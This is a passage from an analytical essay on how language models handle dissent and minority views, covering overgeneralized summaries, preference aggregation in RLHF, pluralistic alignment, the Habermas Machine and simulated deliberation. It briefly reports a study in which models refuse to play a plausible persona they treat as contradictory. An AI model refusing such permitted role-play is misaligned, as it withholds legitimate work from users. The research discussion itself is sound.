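The study recommends Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. That is a generous reading for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts, a difference that only narrowly missed statistical significance.

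The three kinds of broadening aren't equally serious either. Changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "is associated" counts as overgeneralizing, though it may not mislead anyone. In the detailed breakdown for the older models, the number of summaries counted as overgeneralizing always equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. Generics are also in the present tense, so many of these summaries made the more serious change to a generic claim as well. But the headline rates don't show how many only changed "was" to "is".

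Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 600 model-written summaries of full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions weren't significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for models as for experts, but this doesn't mean that such conclusions were five times as common. These experts write for other doctors, and a university press office might well have drawn broader conclusions.

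People make this kind of mistake too. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. But the comparison with experts covered only the 600 article summaries, none of which came from Llama.

No independent group appears to have repeated the test on current models. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied a different question in a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*. They asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how widely various findings apply. Laypeople rated generic claims as applying more widely than most scientists did, and the models' ratings were higher still. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. If a model turns a qualified finding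 into a generic claim, a lay reader may take it to cover more people than the scientist who wrote the paper would.

Scientists' own writing may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed about as common. This could be because models remove hedges from researchers' drafts, or because the field itself changed. Even a faithful summary would reproduce the added confidence.

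### A dissenter among several sources

Suppose a user supplies ten papers on the grooves of Phobos, and only one attributes them to Mars's gravity. A model could report that researchers attribute the grooves to a boulder. This generic statement leaves out the dissenting paper, just as one about patients leaves out those the treatment didn't help. A better summary would give the number of papers supporting each explanation and the dissenting paper's main reason.

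Tests with contradictory documents give some idea of how likely a model is to produce the better summary. *Thomson* (2026) describes a FaithEval item in which two documents give different names for a character. The model has to report the conflict rather than choose a name. *Thomson* compares this task to finding contradictions in legal material.

Sun and colleagues gave models two passages, one that agreed with what the model had learned and one that contradicted it, and expected the model to present both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 out of 100 when the contradictory passage was implausible and 59.7 when it was plausible, so it had more trouble with the disagreements a reader would most want to know about. When the researchers repeated the contradictory passage several times in a related test, the models made fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining mistakes favored whichever answer appeared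 more often. A position that nine papers repeat would have the same advantage over one that appears once.

Extra documents can also weaken the influence of a single text without contradicting it. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, the rate at which GPT-4o adopted the false answer when its memory was right fell from 58% to 38%. But the extra documents also reduced how often Claude Opus followed a correct document when its memory was wrong, from 90% to 78%. A correct text that departs from the consensus could lose influence in the same way.

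These experiments concern short factual answers, so they don't show how often a summary of ten papers would omit the one about gravity. Spitale and Germani (2026) propose in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI tools for searching the literature should report how much they removed and how easily a reader could recover it. For the Phobos papers, a tool could do this by listing each position with links to the papers that support it.

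### Models agree on what matters

As with open-ended questions, asking several models about a text may reveal little that one of them missed. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the sentences that models rank as important with those that people highlight for their own purposes. They used 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 web documents from the platform run by their employer, Glasp. Eighteen models ranked every sentence in each document, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

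In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model was left with 14. Two readers had about 4.1 of these in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Some overlap is inevitable because both people and models favor certain positions and lengths, such as sentences near the beginning. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how much overlap they would expect from sentences of similar position and length, and subtracted it:

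excess agreement = (actual overlap − expected overlap) / number of sentences chosen

Pairs of readers had an average excess agreement of 0.040. The median pair of models had 0.093, or 2.3 times the readers' average, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 0.203, or 5.1 times the readers' average. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did.

The size of the gap depends partly on the procedure. Many readers highlighted more than 14 sentences, and the researchers kept a random selection, but they always kept a model's top choices. When they also took random selections from longer lists of the models' choices, the figure for GPT-5.4 and Claude fell to 0.122, still about three times the readers' figure. The models also had identical instructions, while the readers had none and may have wanted very different things from a document.

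The models predicted what people would highlight fairly well. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with readers about as well as another reader would (0.047). But a panel of models lacks the variety of a group of readers. Suppose each reader or model has a 20% chance of choosing a dissenting sentence. Five readers who choose independently would all miss it 33% of the time (0.8⁵), but five models that always made the same choices would miss it 80% of the time. Real models fall in between, and the study didn't check whether the sentences they passed over contained dissent.

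Changing the task affected the model's choices more than rewording the instruction. When the researchers paraphrased the instruction to rank sentences by importance, the model's agreement with its original choices was 91% as high as when they repeated the instruction unchanged. When they instead asked it to predict what a reader would highlight, agreement was only 39% as high, though the model may simply have been worse at that task. A user who wants to know where an author departs from the field should therefore probably ask for that directly, rather than ask a second model for a summary.

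## Training on many people's ratings

Asking a model where an author differs from others in the field works only if the model can give something other than its default answer. That default depends partly on how people rated other replies during training, and those people often disagreed. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines their judgments into one score for each reply, so a view that most raters disliked can almost disappear from the model's default answers.

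### From comparisons to a score

Raters see a prompt with two candidate replies and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a number r, so that the gaps between the numbers predict the raters' choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

Suppose 70% of raters prefer X to Y. The formula gives 0.7 when X's score exceeds Y's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if every rater picked X seven times out of ten. So the scores don't distinguish a minority with a firm opposing view from random noise.

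Next, developers train the assistant to produce replies with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the exact solution for the ideal case where training finds the best possible balance. With a penalty weight of β (they use the letter for its inverse), the probability of each reply y becomes proportional to

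starting probability of y × e^(r(y)/β)

If X and Y start out equally likely and β is 1, the odds of X become 7 to 3, so the assistant gives X 70% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the odds are 7/3 to the tenth power, or nearly 4,800 to 1, and Y appears about 0.02% of the time. Even if the starting model gave Y 90% of the time, Y would fall to about 0.2%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that with no penalty at all, the method always picks the top-scoring reply, which can't reflect a lack of consensus.

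The match at β = 1 also depends on the base model starting out evenly split. A base model that had already learned the 70–30 split from its training text would give X about 84% of the time after training on the ratings, because that training would count the same majority a second time.

### How a compromise wins

Suppose raters compare three replies to a moral question. Reply A takes a side, B goes through the considerations without choosing, and C declines to answer. Sixty percent of the raters agree with A's side and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each reply wins its comparisons.

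| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total, although most raters prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people choosing a color. Adding up pairwise wins like this is a voting rule called the Borda count.

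*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary preference learning ranks replies by Borda count when something that affects the ratings, such as who the rater is, doesn't appear in the data. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a single best fit exists.

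Ignoring that small penalty, the scores fit best when each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Since a reply's predicted wins rise with its score, a reply with more actual wins must have a higher score. In the example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. The reward model then predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. The sum, 1.2, matches A's actual total, but A actually beats B 60% of the time. If the assistant starts out giving the three replies equally often, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 makes it give B about 95% of the time and A less than 5%.

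A divided group may want a compromise when someone drafts one openly. But here nobody chose the compromise, and it isn't labeled as one. Halpern and colleagues connect this with a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it favors bland options over distinctive ones with both strong support and strong opposition. That could be one source of the caution Peter Singer noticed in his chatbot.

Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions. Developers have few comparisons for any one prompt, so the reward model has to generalize from them. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. In the example, A would then win because it beats both other replies, and the 40% would get their last choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the assistant on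 the comparisons, still has no rule for whose preferences count.

The outcome also depends on which replies the raters see. Suppose the candidates include four near-identical versions of A, and raters split evenly when comparing them with one another. Each version then has 2.7 wins to B's 2.6, so A beats B even though no rater has changed their mind. Since the candidates usually come from a language model, this kind of repetition can favor the answers the model already produces most often, and a position it never produces gets no votes.

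### What the comparisons leave out

Comparisons record which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Those users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Suppose mentioning the grants makes a reply one point less useful to each of the 80% of users who don't need the information and twenty points more useful to each of the other 20%. The reply is then 3.2 points more useful per user on average, but it loses four comparisons out of five.

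In their analysis, the learned ranking does generally match the average benefit if differences between raters add the same kind of random variation to every reply. But no method that uses only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case, even with unlimited data.

The Borda count also rewards raters for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% in the earlier example pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, so A, the reply they wanted, would win.

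In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on ratings from two groups with conflicting tastes in replies. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large and to 42% when it was ten times as large. Guessing would be right half the time, so at ten to one the model tended to score the replies the minority disliked higher. GPT-4 simulated the raters by following written preferences, which probably makes the two groups more sharply divided than real ones.

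### Opinion polls as a test

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models and compared each model's probabilities for the answer options with the answers of Americans in 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the US population as a whole than any model's were.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its opinions seemed to converge on the most common views of liberals and moderates, including near-universal approval of Joe Biden. Yet on the study's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, its agreement with liberals was 0.721, compared with 0.774 for the base model davinci. Agreement fell for all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. After the training, the model was closer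 to liberals than to the other groups, but it was no better at representing the range of liberals' views.

The scale favors models that spread their probability widely. Ada, the smallest of the nine, scored highest with every ideological and income group, though it's unlikely to have been the best at modeling Americans' opinions. The study also can't isolate the effect of the ratings, since some of the tuned models had other kinds of training. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

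Still, the narrowing also occurred in other companies' models. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) used questions from international opinion surveys to compare several model families before and after post-training. The distance between Gemma's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. For GPT-3 it barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42.

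### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed for a reason the data doesn't record. They tested this by training a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without labeling which standard applied. The replies themselves could explain a 0.53 share of the variation in scores for the mixed data, but 0.89 and 0.77 when the researchers trained on each kind separately. The lower share for the mixed data shows that the method detected the hidden disagreement.

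Detecting disagreement among raters helped only once the researchers added a rule for using it. When they scored each reply by the low end of its range, the reward model preferred harmful replies to trick prompts 13% of the time, down from 25% with ordinary training, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. That trade is sensible for safety, but the same rule would harm minority opinions because it marks down any reply that divides the raters.

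Chakraborty and colleagues protect minorities more directly. Their method groups raters by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then refitting the models. It then trains the assistant to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. In one test, this helped the minority without hurting the majority. The resulting model beat the starting model 60% of the time by the smaller group's standards and 57.5% by the larger group's, compared with 45% and 55% for ordinary training with a 10-to-1 majority.

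The method adds work for developers, who have to keep track of who gave each rating, decide how many groups there are, and train a reward model for each. The researchers had built their data from two groups, so they knew the right number in advance. Some of the preferences were also compatible. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive movie reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a single review could satisfy both.

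Opposing positions are harder to handle. If each rater in the three-reply example gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, the fairest policy under this rule, ignoring the penalty for drifting, is to give B two-thirds of the time and A one-third. Each group then gets 4/3 points on average. The 40% no longer always get A, but there is still one policy for everyone. To report what a particular opponent of A's position thinks, a model must be able to depart from that policy.

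Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap distinguishes three goals that people often conflate as "pluralism". An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas a society considers acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does. A steerable model gives the answer that fits a perspective the user names.

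David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours shows how these goals differ. An Overton-pluralistic answer would include his view alongside its rivals. A distributionally pluralistic model would assert it as often as philosophers do, which is rarely. Only steerability concerns how a model answers when someone asks for Lewis's view.

If a model is meant to list the reasonable answers, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the list can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Matching the opinions of a population requires choosing the population, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. If users can steer the model toward a perspective, developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "conservative" can lead the model to stereotype.

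### Does pooled training set only the default?

A defender of pooled ratings can reply that they determine an assistant's answer only when nobody specifies a viewpoint. Users can still ask for another viewpoint, and the assistant may even have become better at following such instructions. Some evidence supports this reply. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found that models with RLHF training were more steerable than others, though they gave less diverse accounts of each persona. In the digital-twin research, a post-trained model also predicted a person much better when given their interview and survey answers than when given only demographic facts.

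But a model can respond strongly to a label without becoming more accurate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore recommend measuring the distance to real people's answers before and after steering:

improvement = distance before steering − distance after steering

Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and the model's default is 50% support. If naming the group raises the model's support to 95%, the error grows from 10 points to 35. The improvement is then −25 points, even though the instruction changed the model's answer. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest including questions on which groups hardly differ, because naming a group should hardly change a faithful model's answers to them.

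Even a model that passed this test for groups could fail with individuals, especially those with unusual combinations of views. Liu and colleagues tested such combinations, for example a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were 9.7% less steerable toward these than toward more typical combinations. The difference was modest and the models were older, but they sometimes gave the stereotypical view even though the prompt explicitly stated a different one.

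*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real respondents to Pew surveys, many of whom have unusual combinations of views. With only a backstory in the prompt, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters chose the respondent's answer 27% to 29% of the time on average. On politics, all three scored exactly 13.8%. Different models would be unlikely to get identical scores if they were imitating individuals, so they were probably giving the same stock answers for everyone.

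Chu and colleagues then trained a compact representation of each person, pulling it toward the answers that person had given and away from the other options. This raised the averages to between 38% and 41%. On politics, Llama rose to 48.4% and Mistral to 47.2%, but these gains may not show that the models had learned individual views. In an intermediate version of the test, the spread between runs for both Llama and Qwen is consistent with one run at 13.8% and another at 47.2%. Jumping between the same two scores suggests that the models had switched to a more popular stock answer. On religion, Llama's accuracy fell from 19.2% to 18.5%. The averages also mix typical and atypical respondents, so they are weak evidence that the method preserves unusual views.

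Larger models seem better at expressing a range of views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave political personas to models of several sizes. The larger ones spread out more widely across a two-dimensional map of political views, and only they made good use of detailed descriptions. But some ideological combinations remained harder to reach than others, and the study couldn't determine whether the cause was the training text or post-training. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports the more basic obstacle that a model may refuse to play a persona it treats as contradictory, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, even though such people exist.

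*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether post-training itself is the cause by comparing base models from three families with their instruction-tuned versions. The models saw example answers, often from one person, and then predicted the next. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot replies someone would like, which is close to what the tuning teaches. On ordinary tests of ability, tuning helped more often than it hurt, so the models hadn't simply become worse at learning from examples.

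The losses in accuracy could be small. Gemma's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. Its probabilities changed much more. The base model gave the person's real answer a geometric mean probability of about 22%, while the tuned model gave it less than 2%. When the tuned model was wrong, it had given the person's real answer almost no probability. Low penalty weights have the same effect in the first calculation, though instruction tuning includes more than training on ratings.

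The objection is partly right. Pooled training doesn't erase minority views, and a model will often reproduce a person's actual position if the user supplies it. But pooled training does appear to make the model's default harder to overcome when it has only a few clues about someone, and those clues matter most when the person is unusual.

*Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2025) reports that steering a model with only 50 annotated samples consistently beat prompting, with or without examples. The paper tested this on tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching national opinion surveys, so the results don't show how well the method would work for one person.

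In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues address that problem more directly. They train a base model on data from more than 40 sources, many of which contain several answers by the same person. The model learns to start with a wide range of possible answers and narrow it as it sees more from that person. On new multiple-choice tasks, this improved the probabilities that models assigned to answers in 14 of 15 comparisons with the base models. Accuracy rose in 3, fell in 2 and stayed about the same in the rest, so most of the benefit came from not ruling out the right answer too early. However, the training data contains no ordinary chat, and a developer who wanted both this flexibility and a polished assistant would still need a way to combine them.

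## Drafting one statement for a divided group

Training on pooled ratings can produce a compromise that nobody asked for, but sometimes people want one, such as when a committee needs a joint position. Researchers at DeepMind have built two systems that draft joint statements from people's written opinions. A blend is appropriate for this purpose, as long as it draws on what the group's members think and nobody mistakes it for each member's own view.

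### Predicting each person's reaction

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the first system. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on earlier statements that participants rated highly for quality.

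A second model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate statement. Its input was the question, the candidate and one member's opinion. Unlike an ordinary RLHF reward model, it made a separate prediction for each person, so five people and 16 candidates required 80 predictions, which the system then combined.

To combine them, the researchers used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

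group score = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is a member's predicted agreement, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. Suppose four members would give statement X a 6 and the fifth would give it a 1, while all five would give statement Y a 4. When α is 0, the formula is a plain average, and X wins 5 to 4. When α is 2, X's score drops to 3, so Y wins with 4. But in the experiments, the choice of formula did not reliably change how much people agreed with the statements, even for the least satisfied member.

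People might agree with any fluent, sensible statement, whatever they had written themselves. To test this, the researchers secretly left one or two members' opinions out of some drafts. Those members agreed with the statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale than members whose opinions the system had used, but rated its quality about the same. So individual opinions affected the content, though the difference in agreement was modest.

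### A simulated election

The second system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Like the first system, the Habermas Machine predicts each member's reactions separately, but it turns the predictions into rankings rather than averaging scores. Averaging assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it gives more influence to people who exaggerate.

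The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks the statement that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. The Borda count, by contrast, can favor a widely shared second choice. The Schulze method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, typically about 65 words long.
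2. The system generates 16 candidates, predicts how each member would rank them and keeps the winner. It repeats this to produce several finalists.
3. The members rank the finalists themselves.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank those.
6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

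They preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, revisions that used the critiques ranked higher than revisions made without them, so the improvement didn't come only from a second try.

### Human mediators and changed minds

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators weren't professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements after critiques.

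Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They also thought its statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The study's summary slightly overstates these results by listing perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

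The discussions also changed some people's minds. The researchers measured a group's agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on one side from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. That is equivalent to one person switching sides in about every five discussions, since one switch in a group of five changes the score by 40 points. In the first set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

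Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. People also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

When members disagreed at first, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. So some of the new agreement came from dissenters joining the majority. If they were persuaded, a statement that reflects their new position represents them accurately.

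### How much the minority counted

Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence with embeddings. For each question, they embedded one sentence agreeing with the proposal and another disagreeing with it. They scored every opinion and group statement by its position along the line from the disagreeing sentence to the agreeing one. They then looked for weights, adding up to 1, that made the weighted sum of the members' scores best match the scores of the group statements. The minority's influence was the sum of its members' weights.

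Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the initial statements matched that share, at 0.29. After the critiques it rose to 0.36. The researchers think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision takes those objections into account.

Suppose everyone in the majority scores 1 and everyone in the minority scores −1. With these weights, the initial statement scores 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and the revised one scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so both still lean toward the majority. But a statement could score 0.28 by explaining both sides' reasons, or by being vague and leaning slightly toward yes. The opinions' scores also explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed with the proposals. The result is good evidence that the machine's statements didn't simply repeat the majority's position, but weaker evidence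 that they preserved what the minority said.

An average can also hide groups in which the minority had no influence. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In the earlier example, X beats Y by four votes to one, however much the fifth member dislikes X. The paper describes a hypothetical case with 99 interchangeable neutral candidates and one that insults a minority, in which the insulting candidate wins if a slight majority prefers it.

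One proposal is to give every minority a veto in proportion to its size. A minority could block a candidate statement if all its members ranked the same large share of the candidates above that statement, and a smaller minority would need a larger share. With 16 candidates and a group of five, two people could block a statement if they both preferred the same ten others. One person alone would need to prefer 13 others, so each member could rule out their bottom three.

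In simulations with preferences generated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did badly by this standard. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually did well, but not when the model was poorly matched to the population. The veto can block a statement that a minority hates, but it can't add the minority's view if the system generates no candidate statement that expresses it.

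### Saying something that everyone can accept

The easiest statement for a large group to accept may be one that says very little. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who developed the Habermas Machine, say its statements were informative in groups of five, but concede that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements".

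They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, drafting a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. People could inspect the text at every stage, which would make mistakes easier to find. But if only one person at each table held a view, all 100 table statements could leave it out, and the final statement would then omit a position that 100 people share.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on blandness from a public website launched since then, where AI agents deliberate for their users. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The researchers compared this with nine other methods on ten of the site's deliberations. Two language models judged whether each statement represented the agents' opinions better than a standard draft did, and rated its concreteness from 1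 to 5.

| Method | Beat the standard draft (GPT / Claude) | Concreteness (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both as representative and as concrete as possible, because naming an actor or a deadline loses some supporters. That is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from one judge, GPT, which rated specific statements as much less representative. Claude rated them as only slightly less representative, and no human participants rated the statements.

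### Endorsed but not represented

In an example that Bakker and colleagues chose at random from divisive questions, three people discussed lowering speed limits. One was in favor, citing pollution, fuel use and road deaths. Another thought most limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced further, and the third was mostly happy with the current limits. The system wrote, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It also wrote that the authorities should enforce limits more strictly near schools and teach drivers how speeding affects fuel use and pollution.

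The statement includes the first person's reasons, but as an argument for education instead of lower limits. A reader couldn't tell that anyone had wanted lower limits. Even if all three people accepted the statement as a compromise, it would be a poor account of what they think. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a text as unanimous and use it to justify actions that the minority opposes.

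Tessler and colleagues asked people which text best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement in two-thirds of cases and their own original opinion in one-third. Endorsement alone wouldn't have identified the cases in which people preferred their original opinion.

Participants may also endorse a statement because they trust its source. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a response by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that people may have misunderstood the machine's design and so seen it as more objective than it is.

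In their original article, Tessler and colleagues had already considered whether agreement is worth seeking. They argued that people may endorse a group statement because they consider the process fair. This partly concedes that endorsement isn't representation, since approving of a process is different from holding the view it produces. Their other argument, that a group statement needn't express a single view, is more convincing. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, a format the developers also recommend in their later essay. For the speed limits, it could say that all three people wanted safer roads but only one supported lower limits generally. This wouldn't misrepresent anyone, though it might be less useful to an official who has to set a limit.

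Other critics question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Alessandro Volpe's argument that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organized around consensus. It concludes from this and similar criticism that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions. People using the Habermas Machine can contest the statement through their critiques, but not the predictions behind it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people the rankings the model predicts for them so they can correct any mistakes.

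### When agents replace the people

In the Habermas Machine, the model's predictions only narrow the candidate statements, and real people still write the opinions, rank the finalists and raise objections. Some researchers simulate the whole discussion instead. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested this approach by replaying 100 human discussions with AI agents.

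The people had been solving the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle, using the same DeepSeek model in either chat or reasoning mode.

In the 45 groups where every human had posted, 51.1% of the human groups ended with everyone giving the same answer. The simulated groups did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points. Shao's original plan compared all 100 groups and found gaps of 62 and 72 points, but these were partly due to people who never posted, whose old answers counted as disagreement. He chose the fairer 45-group comparison after seeing the results. Another comparison, based on the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, gave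 almost the same gaps.

The agents could agree and still be wrong. In reasoning mode, 84% of the groups agreed on the correct answer to the original puzzle and 12% on a wrong one. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the groups agreed just as often, but 74% of them settled on a wrong answer.

Some of the agreement didn't require discussion. On the original puzzle, reasoning agents that couldn't see one another's messages still all gave the same answer in 91% of groups, probably because copies of one model solve a familiar puzzle the same way. Chat agents all gave the same answer in only 31% of groups when they couldn't see the messages, and in 87% when they could. The share of groups agreeing on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% to 32%. When several copies of a model are asked to represent different people, a shared default can therefore look like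 agreement.

The agents may not always agree too much. In a small test on the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups, the agents stuck to their assigned opinions more than the people did. The test is too small to establish a pattern, but its topic is closer than a logic puzzle to the political questions the Habermas Machine handles.

Habermolt's agents take part in real deliberations, often without their users present. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and can later use that record to write opinions on new topics. These opinions were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The averages are weaker evidence than this repeated opening, because there were only 33 interview-based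 opinions and the users who gave interviews may have differed from the rest.

Users can correct anything their agent writes, and the site emails them each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many may never have read what their agents wrote. When users correct their agent's stored record, the change affects only its future opinions. The old ones still count in earlier deliberations unless the user finds and edits each one.

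## Acting on one person's stated wishes

An unconscious patient can't correct an agent that speaks for them, as Habermolt's users can. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive, a document that records the treatment someone would want if they lost the ability to decide. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

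In such cases doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. In many countries the surrogate must try to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. Under the alternative "best interests" standard, the surrogate chooses whatever most promotes the patient's overall well-being.

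The factual question is what the patient, S, would choose (position fidelity). What most patients want is evidence of her choice, but a surrogate who simply attributed the majority's choice to her would be presenting a consensus composite as her decision.

### How well surrogates do

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reviews 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical emergencies and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

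When people predict what someone else would want, they may partly be reporting their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would choose much as they did.

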